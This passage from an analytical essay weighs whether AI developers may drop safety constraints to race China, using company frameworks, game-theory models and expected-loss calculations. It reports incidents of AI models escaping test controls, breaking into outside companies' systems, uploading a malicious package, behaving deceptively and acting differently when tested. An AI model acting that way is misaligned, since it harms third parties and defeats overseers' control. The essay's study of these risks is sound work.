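| When a rival's conduct matters | Anthropic lacks clear evidence that it is ahead, or strong evidence that its rivals are careful | OpenAI has confirmed that a rival has built or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
| Limit on total risk | The company must explain why the benefits justify the risks | No meaningful increase in severe risk |
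| Limit set by rivals | Match careful rivals | Stay more protective than the careless one |
| What the public learns | A risk report, with some parts removed | That OpenAI has made the change, with information to support its claim to be more protective |
| Search for less risky options | Partial: the company must discuss the benefits of keeping existing models or building better ones | None |

OpenAI's clause comes much closer to meeting the necessity condition, because it responds to confirmed events and forbids a net increase in risk. Its weak point is the comparison with the other developer. If the worst developer has almost no safeguards, a company can have stronger ones that still protect very little. The clause also does not require OpenAI to look for another response, such as helping the rival fix its model or asking a government to intervene.

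The clause may not last. OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August, after one of its models came close to a critical threshold for hacking ability. In the breach, OpenAI's models got past their controls during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI was adding constraints in the middle of the race. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results.

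### How close China is, and what it wants

In late 2026, the best openly available Chinese models are some months behind the strongest public American ones. The leading American companies also have stronger unreleased models, and Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so outsiders cannot measure the full gap. Test scores are also an imperfect guide to who would first build a system that gives a country a decisive advantage.

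A gap of some months is small enough to worry about, but it is longer than the delay that many safeguards cause. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. If an American lead were six months, a figure chosen only for illustration, a twelve-day pause would use up about 7 per cent of it. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs. On the crude assumption that this slows everything in proportion, five months of work would take the company six.

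The setbacks from safeguards seem larger to a company, because its closest rivals are usually other American companies. OpenAI could fall behind Google or Anthropic in weeks. But Aschenbrenner feared a dictatorship's victory, and the United States would not lose its lead over China if one Californian company overtook another. A company that cites the race with China therefore has to consider how far a safeguard would set back the country, rather than its own market position. It could still argue that its American rival is reckless and would cause a disaster itself, but that would be a different danger and would need evidence about that rival.

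Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Neither country has imposed secrecy or technology controls comparable to those of the nuclear arms race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that would benefit from lighter regulation.

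A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false, and a secret programme would leave little public evidence. NBC News reported in October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Aims can also change quickly. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it believes the United States is racing, which would make the American forecast come true.

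The danger could arise even if the Chinese government has no plan to reach superintelligence first. Ordinary commercial competition might lead Chinese companies to it, and the government could then take control of what they built. This is the best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh, and it supports watching Chinese progress closely and keeping some lead. But the United States has more time against a competitor that is behind and may not be trying to win than against a hostile programme about to overtake it. On the evidence in late 2026, the danger is possible and very grave, but nobody has shown that it is close in Walzer's sense.

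### Other ways to stay ahead

The United States can protect a lead over China by slowing China down. Training advanced AI takes many specialised chips, and American export controls restrict which ones China can buy. Yet the government has repeatedly loosened the controls and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as evidence that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

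The loosening of these controls also weakens any claim of necessity. A government can hardly say that it must expose the world to a less safe AI system to stay ahead while it sells its rival the means of catching up. Defenders of the sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and reduce the incentive to develop substitutes. If so, the controls are a weaker alternative than they look. They will also become less effective over time, because better algorithms are likely to let developers build very capable systems with widely available hardware. But to be a real alternative to dropping a safeguard, controls only need to delay the rival by about as much time as the safeguard adds to development.

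A company can also protect its lead by preventing rivals from stealing its model. The results of training are stored in the model's weights, a large set of numbers that can be copied. If Chinese spies take the weights of the best American model, the months its developer saved by skipping tests will have helped China too. Security is therefore both a safety constraint and a way to win, so dropping it to go faster would make no sense by the racers' own argument.

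Anthropic thinks developers of systems able to automate AI research will need security roughly at level 4 on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. That level is meant to stop most standard operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic recommends it for the industry, while for itself it promises ambitious research projects on security and says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of such advanced AI. So companies could still do a good deal to protect their lead before giving up other safeguards.

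In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter one another from seizing a decisive advantage in AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close to it. A government relying on this threat would not have to win the race, because it could stop anyone else from winning.

Critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in their reply *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the threats would work. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. Bombing its data centres might, but China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over an activity that looks harmless. They add that a state might still take the risk if it saw its rival's AI improving explosively. Sabotage could then lead to nuclear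 war, so a government can't assume it is one of the less harmful options. Spying on the rival's progress, which deterrence would require anyway, carries much less risk and would at least show whether there is an emergency.

When the competitor is domestic, the obvious alternative to dropping safety constraints is law. If the United States required every large developer to run the same tests, none would lose ground to another by running them. GovAI notes that company frameworks like Anthropic's have already been a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. A law slows the country somewhat against China, but it removes the pressure that Anthropic and Kaplan describe, at least where the careless competitor is American.

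Companies can also act together. In late November 2026 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted analysis, the company argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, and describes its own pause as costly. Yet two months after pausing, it was still one of the leading developers. *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026), a briefing from the same site, objects that the proposal leaves open who would check whether a developer could spot risky behaviour. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also supports government action to help developers monitor one another and coordinate their pace.

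These offers could reinforce each other. Anthropic has promised to match competitors that can demonstrate strong safety measures, and OpenAI wants common limits. If Google and the others joined, each company could hold back on condition that the rest did too. The companies would still need a way to check on each other, and the arrangement would leave out Chinese developers unless they agreed to join. But the companies cannot count it as a failure until somebody has seriously tried it, just as the Americans in 1945 could not count negotiation as a failure before making an offer.

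### Agreements with China

An agreement between the United States and China would deal with the danger most directly, and the two governments have begun to talk. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI under human control at all times.

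On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a broader agreement among nations that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

So far these are statements of intent. They don't limit what anyone may build, and an American official could not responsibly assume that China will slow down because of them. But they do matter to whether dropping safety constraints is a last resort, because it is harder to claim that the other side would never accept limits when the leaders of both countries have publicly said they want them.

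People who favour racing have a strong argument that a treaty would be hard to verify and might come too late. AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, and experts' estimates of what a system can do are imprecise and often wrong. A government could run a secret project in an ordinary data centre. Even if inspectors could detect it, both sides might refuse to let them in. Disagreements over inspection have long obstructed proposals for international control of atomic energy. Negotiations may also take years. If superintelligence is only a year or two away, the race could be over before an agreement is reached, and a country that had slowed down in the meantime would have lost.

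A treaty banning superintelligence would need intrusive inspections, and it would be reckless for one side to disarm based only on the other's promise. But rival governments could start with agreements that need much less trust, such as warning each other about accidents or sharing methods for keeping AI systems under control. Neither side would lose much if the other cheated. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if other forms of cooperation fail, because it would make whoever finishes first more likely to know how to build a safe system. They also suggest that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements.

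The worry about delay applies mainly to treaties. Export controls, better security, domestic law and closer monitoring of Chinese progress do not require China's consent, so the United States can pursue them while it negotiates. It can also continue development during negotiations. The relevant comparison is between dropping a safeguard and keeping it while using several of these measures together. Short timelines strengthen the case for racing in one respect, since a three-month delay matters more if the race will end in a year than if it will last for twenty. But they also leave less time to correct whatever goes wrong after a safeguard is dropped.

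### One constraint at a time

AI companies work under many safety constraints, which differ greatly in how much they burden development and in what might replace them. People who argue for racing usually treat these as a single constraint that a country can drop. But showing that one is too burdensome does not justify dropping the rest, so each needs its own comparison with the alternatives.

| Constraint | Cost in a race | What to try before dropping it |
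|---|---|---|
| Filters that stop the public from misusing a model | Little effect on development, though they may delay a release or annoy customers | Release the model to fewer people and keep developing it |
| Monitoring AI systems inside the company | About 20 per cent in extra computing at OpenAI | Buy more computing power, or watch the riskiest work most closely |
| A short pause after an incident | Twelve days at OpenAI in autumn 2026 | Pause only the systems involved |
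| Protecting model weights from theft | Slower work for researchers | Nothing, because dropping it helps the rival |
| A long delay until a strong safety case exists | Possibly the whole lead | Common rules, export controls, an agreement with China |

The first four would take little time compared with a lead of some months, and a company that dropped them to beat China would struggle to show that it had to. The long delay is the hard case, because nobody knows how long it would take to make a convincing safety case for a system more capable than its makers, and a country that waited for one while its rival did not could lose its lead altogether. Anthropic's worry about pausing alone is most reasonable here. Even so, a company that cannot promise to wait indefinitely could promise to wait for three months, or until there is good evidence that a careless rival is about to overtake it.

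Small delays can also add up. If a company has ten constraints and each takes two weeks, together they use up most of a six-month lead, although no single one threatens it. The company may then have a reason to drop some of them, and it should begin with those that provide the least safety per week of delay.

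## Whether dropping AI safety constraints would avert the disaster

Even when a safety constraint is burdensome and has no good substitute, dropping it is pointless if that would not avert the disaster. People who want to race to build superintelligence usually fear domination by a hostile state. A country that builds it first and then loses control of it would escape that domination, but its people might all die. Success must therefore mean avoiding both rival domination and loss of control. A measure that reduces one of these dangers fails the net test if it increases the other by more.

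### The claim that racing defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons to fear a race. The case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument.

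A system that could defeat the armed forces of any great power could also defeat those of the country that built it, so losing control of it would be catastrophic. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage also makes losing control more likely. A lead would be decisive only if it grew too quickly for a rival a few months behind to keep up or interfere, probably because AI systems were designing their own successors. Researchers would then have little time to check whether the methods that controlled one generation still worked on the next. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They claim only that anyone who expects a decisive advantage should think it more likely than someone who expects slow progress.

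They make a similar argument about war. If China's leaders believed that an American project would permanently end their security, they would have a reason to attack its data centres before it was finished. The United States would struggle to keep such a large project secret. If Chinese spies could steal the results, the American lead would shrink, and if they could not, China would have a stronger reason to attack. Even a successful project might defeat its purpose, because the few people who controlled the system would have overwhelming power at home as well as abroad.

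This argument is strongest against people who expect an intelligence explosion. A government might instead want to stay ahead because it expects AI to gradually strengthen its economy and army. Katzke and Futerman do not object to that aim, which does not require a race to superintelligence. But if progress is gradual, coming second is not a disaster of the kind Walzer meant, and the government can't claim an emergency.

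Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also argue, in *Against racing to AGI*, that racing can make safety research less useful. They borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its systems are no more capable than it knows how to handle. Much safety research consists of tests that show when a developer is about to exceed that limit. These tests are useful only if the developer can stop when they reveal a danger, and a racing developer often feels that it can't.

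They also point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before a stronger one replaces it. More capable systems may help with safety research, as Aschenbrenner hopes, but they would help for longer if development were slower. Laws, treaties and public debate also take time, and better AI may not speed them up much.

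Rendall and colleagues add that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose ten developers each judge whether a system is safe to build. If nine correctly decide that it isn't and the tenth disagrees, the tenth builds it. A race makes this worse because it rewards the developer with the most optimistic estimate.

### Careful leaders and careless rivals

People who favour racing can reply that if somebody is going to build superintelligence, it had better be a developer that takes the danger seriously. This is a good reason to want a careful developer ahead, but not a reason to make it less careful. If it drops enough safeguards, it will win with a system no safer than its rival's, and the only benefit will be that a better government or company is in charge, assuming anyone can control the system.

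Another reply is that one developer's restraint changes little if the others carry on. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which disputes this argument, summarises it as the claim that if we don't build the technology, rivals will, and that would be worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a stronger version, which holds that if a rival is already racing, most of the danger exists whatever we do. Joining the race would therefore add only a little danger and make the rival's domination much less likely.

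They take no stand on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless. They deny that any country faces such a rival, because its own choice affects what the rival does. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a small piece of evidence for this. Participants in a simplified race responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Governments may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to treat a rival's conduct as fixed. It also suggests a risk in speeding up, since a leader who does so puts the rival further behind.

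Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a self-interested state would go ahead with developing superintelligence. The United States is close to developing it and believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will develop superintelligence, and it regards Chinese domination as no better than loss of control. It therefore goes ahead, because it prefers a 10 per cent chance of disaster to a 20 per cent chance.

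This result depends on treating the two disasters as equally bad. Suppose China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and its domination would be only 40 per cent as bad as human extinction. Holding back then has an expected loss of 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4), or about 0.09, slightly less than the 0.10 from going ahead. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the atomic bomb and thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending the human race. Someone who agrees with Compton will tolerate much less risk of losing control than a government concerned only with its own survival.

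### How the race models work

Several researchers have studied AI races with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models show which assumptions make restraint sensible, but they can't show how dangerous a real race is, because the researchers choose the payoffs.

An early example is the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that safety slows a team down, the team with the highest score wins, and the chance of disaster depends on the winner's safety level. Disaster is certain at 0 and impossible at 1.

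Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up has to cut its safety to *s* − Δ to catch up. A safe victory is worth 1 to the team that wins it, so catching up is worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster. The runner-up will let the leader win if (1 − *e*) × *s* is at least *s* − Δ, or equivalently if *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the runner-up a reason to catch up.

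With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity to 0.5 reduces that chance to 60 per cent. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a healthy lead leaves room for safety. But the lead in the model, Δ, comes from greater skill. A team that gets ahead by cutting safety has not increased Δ, and it has already given up the safety that a lead was supposed to allow.

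According to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*, more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, information about the other teams can also increase it. A team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that a small cut in safety could put it ahead.

Later models differ in who bears the risk. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety move faster and spend nothing on it, but any disaster harms only them. This may fairly describe a company that ruins itself by releasing a bad product, but it doesn't fit loss of control, which would also harm careful developers and everyone else.

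*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that each choose between cautious and accelerated development. The country that finishes first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra danger.

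Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. This adds (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) to the country's expected payoff and subtracts *c*. With invented figures of *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 0.3, the gain before subtracting *c* is 0.2 × 60 = 12.

| Choices | One's own payoff if *c* = 10 | One's own payoff if *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 70 | 70 |
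| Only we accelerate | 72 | 62 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 48 | 38 |
| Both accelerate | 60 | 50 |

When *c* is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, no matter what its rival does, although both would do better if both were cautious. When *c* is 20, each does best by copying its rival, so mutual caution is stable if they can arrange it. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game.

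In both columns, a country whose rival accelerates does better by accelerating too. This result depends on the assumption that one accelerating country causes the full cost *c*, so a second adds no danger. If each accelerating country instead added its own cost of 20, the payoff when both accelerate would fall to 30, and a country whose rival accelerated would do better to stay cautious and get 38. Abraham and colleagues list the fixed cost among the limitations of their model. The assumption is doubtful for loss of control, because a second reckless project could cause a disaster even if the first did not.

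They also analyse a version in which the countries choose repeatedly until one of them succeeds. Cooperation is easier if success is unlikely in any given round and caution brings good returns in the meantime, so it may become harder as success gets closer. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also for RAND, finds that adding cumulative existential risk to such games could create conditions for cooperation.

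Even if an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, that explains why governments race but does not justify racing, because the payoffs include only the effects on the two countries, not on people elsewhere.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also use payoff tables. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country receives 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Because of the dangers of racing, they lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead might not bring domination, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, a country that races does equally well against a restrained rival and better against a racing one, so racing still has a slight advantage. Their conclusion therefore relies on the claim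 that one country's restraint makes the other's more likely. They do ask readers to take only the ranking of the payoffs seriously, and note that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory.

Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine. This is why they say that inspections need not be perfect. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the required chance would rise to one in two, so cooperation is easier the more strongly states prefer it to a race.

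In these simple games, the countries cannot adjust their speed in response to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. An equilibrium is a pattern of behavior in which neither firm would gain by changing course alone. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and slowing down are equilibria, and at high levels only slowing down is.

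The firms in this model care only about their profits, so a risk that seems low to them could be far too high for everybody else. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms took losses to others into account. They also find that restraint is harder when firms can hide new capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Openness helps firms cooperate here because they can react to one another, whereas information increased the danger in the older model because teams made a single choice and could not react.

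In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan estimates how much a shared rule could achieve. In the model, three companies progress from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any one company destroys all three, but each considers only its own losses and hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving early.

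| Arrangement | Length of the transition | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule allows at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule sets the best pace for the three companies | 69 months | 6% |

These are results for an invented scenario, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The benefit of delay depends on the assumption that safety knowledge keeps growing. If it did not, slowing down would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, so a pause without safety research may achieve very little.

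Gan finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, which would cut the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. In the model, each company contributes a third of the total hazard. If one company adopted the slow pace and the other two carried on unchanged, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 61 per cent. The actual fall would be larger, because the others would respond to such a large change by partly slowing down. Even a 14-point cut would be extremely valuable.

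In the model, safety requirements also reduce the risk even when they do not slow anyone down. If every company had to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 per cent, the companies would race harder with the rest, but the chance of catastrophe would still fall to about 54 per cent. On 29 September 2026, six American AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that covers safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan expects the accord to reduce the danger only through extra safety work.

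### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation can combine the two disasters. Suppose that either we or a rival will build the first superintelligent system. Let *q* be the chance that the rival wins, *r* the chance that our system escapes control if we win, and *s* the chance that the rival's system escapes if it wins. Count loss of control as a loss of 1 and domination by the rival as a loss of *D*. Then:

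Expected loss = *q* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *D*] + (1 − *q*) × *r*

The part in square brackets is the expected loss if the rival wins, since the rival's system either escapes or gives the rival control over everyone else. The last part is the danger from our own system. The figures below are invented. They set *D* to 0.5, which treats domination as half as bad as loss of control.

| Policy | *q* | *r* | *s* | Expected loss |
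|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the constraints | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Drop them | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Drop them, with a smaller increase in risk | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| The same, but the rival answers in kind | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Keep the constraints and improve security | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

If we keep the constraints, a possible rival victory contributes 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 to the expected loss, and our own system contributes 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07, for a total of 0.25. Dropping the constraints makes the rival less likely to win but doubles the danger from our own system. The chance of rival domination falls from 24 to 16 per cent, while the chance that somebody loses control rises from 13 to 20 per cent. Because loss of control counts for twice as much as rival domination, the total expected loss rises to 0.28.

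Dropping the constraints breaks even when *r* is 0.1625, so a ten-percentage-point fall in the rival's chance of winning justifies an increase of only about six points in the danger from our own system. This is because dropping the constraints changes who wins in only one case in ten, but the extra danger is present whenever we win, which is eight cases in ten.

If *r* rises only to 0.15, dropping the constraints passes, with an expected loss of 0.24. An extra 2 per cent chance of a war half as bad as loss of control would cancel the gain. If the rival drops its own constraints in response, our chance of winning returns to what it was, both systems are more dangerous, and the expected loss rises to 0.30.

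Better security does more good than dropping the constraints, even on the more favourable figures. If preventing the theft of our model reduces the rival's chance of winning to 24 per cent without adding any danger, the expected loss is 0.22. Dropping the constraints can therefore be unnecessary even if it is better than the status quo.

The result also depends on *D*. If domination is as bad as loss of control, *D* is 1, and keeping the constraints has an expected loss of 0.37. Dropping them lowers the expected loss only if *r* is below 0.2125, so even the riskier version, with an *r* of 0.20, is slightly better at 0.36. Better security still has the lowest expected loss, at about 0.32. People who think permanent tyranny is no better than extinction can accept more danger from their own system, but they have the same reason to try security first.

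The formula treats our own victory as harmless if our system stays under control, although Katzke and Futerman think such a victory could end democracy at home. It also assumes that somebody will certainly build superintelligence, which excludes an agreement not to build it. Dropping the constraints would be harder to justify if the formula included either possibility.

### How much time the constraints cost

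The calculation assumes that dropping the constraints cuts the rival's chance of winning by ten points. The actual effect depends largely on how much the constraints delay development. The pause OpenAI began on 20 September 2026 lasted twelve days. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported on 28 September that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

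OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the public waited perhaps a month longer for a new one. The delay to development was probably shorter, since a company can keep improving its models without releasing them. OpenAI has said that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

Gan's model gives a rough way to convert time into chances of winning. In Gan's scenario, each month of lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08. The table applies this figure to the calculation above, starting from a 30 per cent chance that the rival wins and a 10 per cent chance that our system escapes. The last column shows the largest increase in the chance of escape that the time saved could justify if *D* is 0.5.

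| Time saved by dropping a constraint | Rival's chance of winning | Largest increase in our own risk that breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | – |
| 12 days | 29.4% | 0.4 points |
| 1 month | 28.4% | 1.1 points |
| 3 months | 25.5% | 3.0 points |
| 7 months | 20% | 6 points |

Cutting the rival's chance from 30 to 20 per cent would require saving about seven months, far longer than any delay OpenAI reported in 2026. But Gan's figure describes companies competing for customers, and a race between states could be more sensitive to time. People who expect an intelligence explosion will say that a single month near the end could decide the race. For one month to have the effect of seven, each month would have to change the odds by a factor of about 1.7. That is possible, but anyone who relies on it should say so and explain why the month can't be saved another way.

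The pauses of 2026 show only that some useful constraints have required little sacrifice so far. A long wait for a safety case could require much more.

### Evidence about losing control

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

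Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, which do not include a separate incident that British government testers reported. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, so the problem is not limited to one developer.

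These incidents are evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of a model's actions through an ordinary mistake, even when they are trying to be careful. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a safety test can find a serious fault before release. This evidence supports keeping such checks, but it doesn't show how much they reduce the chance of a catastrophe. None of the models took lasting control of anything, and a reckless intrusion is very different from permanently escaping human control.

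Results from these models may also not apply fully to more capable ones. Better training might remove some faults, and stronger models might help researchers find others. But a more capable model might hide its aims more successfully, so the absence of concealment in four incidents is weak evidence about later models. Rendall and colleagues report that leading systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response. A good test result may therefore show only how a model behaves during tests.

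Expert estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 per cent of respondents in the same survey saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, which Gan uses, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent if development proceeds at full speed and about 40 per cent if the government limits each company's risk and outside assessors check that risk.

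These are informed judgements about a technology that does not yet exist, and most of them concern AI development as a whole. The calculation requires an estimate of how much a particular safeguard changes the danger from a particular developer's system. An expert who puts the overall risk at 10 per cent might think that one safeguard makes a large difference or none.

The estimates can still show how optimistic a person has to be to favour dropping the constraints. Suppose dropping them would raise our own system's risk from 40 to 75 per cent and again lower the rival's chance of winning from 30 to 20 per cent, while the rival's system carries a 75 per cent risk either way. With *D* at 0.5, the expected loss would rise from 0.54 to 0.78.

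Now suppose that dropping the constraints would raise the danger from our own system only from 1 to 2 per cent, and that the rival's risk is 2 per cent. The expected loss then falls from 0.16 to 0.12, and dropping the constraints passes easily. But this assumes that dropping them saves about seven months. If it saves only one month, the two policies are almost equal on Gan's conversion.

Someone optimistic about control therefore has a coherent case for dropping a very slow constraint, and the incidents of 2026 do not refute it. But the case depends on the winner gaining a decisive advantage and the risk of losing control being very low, and Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to doubt that the two go together. It also depends on precise forecasts. In the main example, dropping the constraints passes the test if the danger from our own system rises by five points and fails if it rises by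 seven, and nobody can yet estimate the danger from a superintelligent system to within two points.
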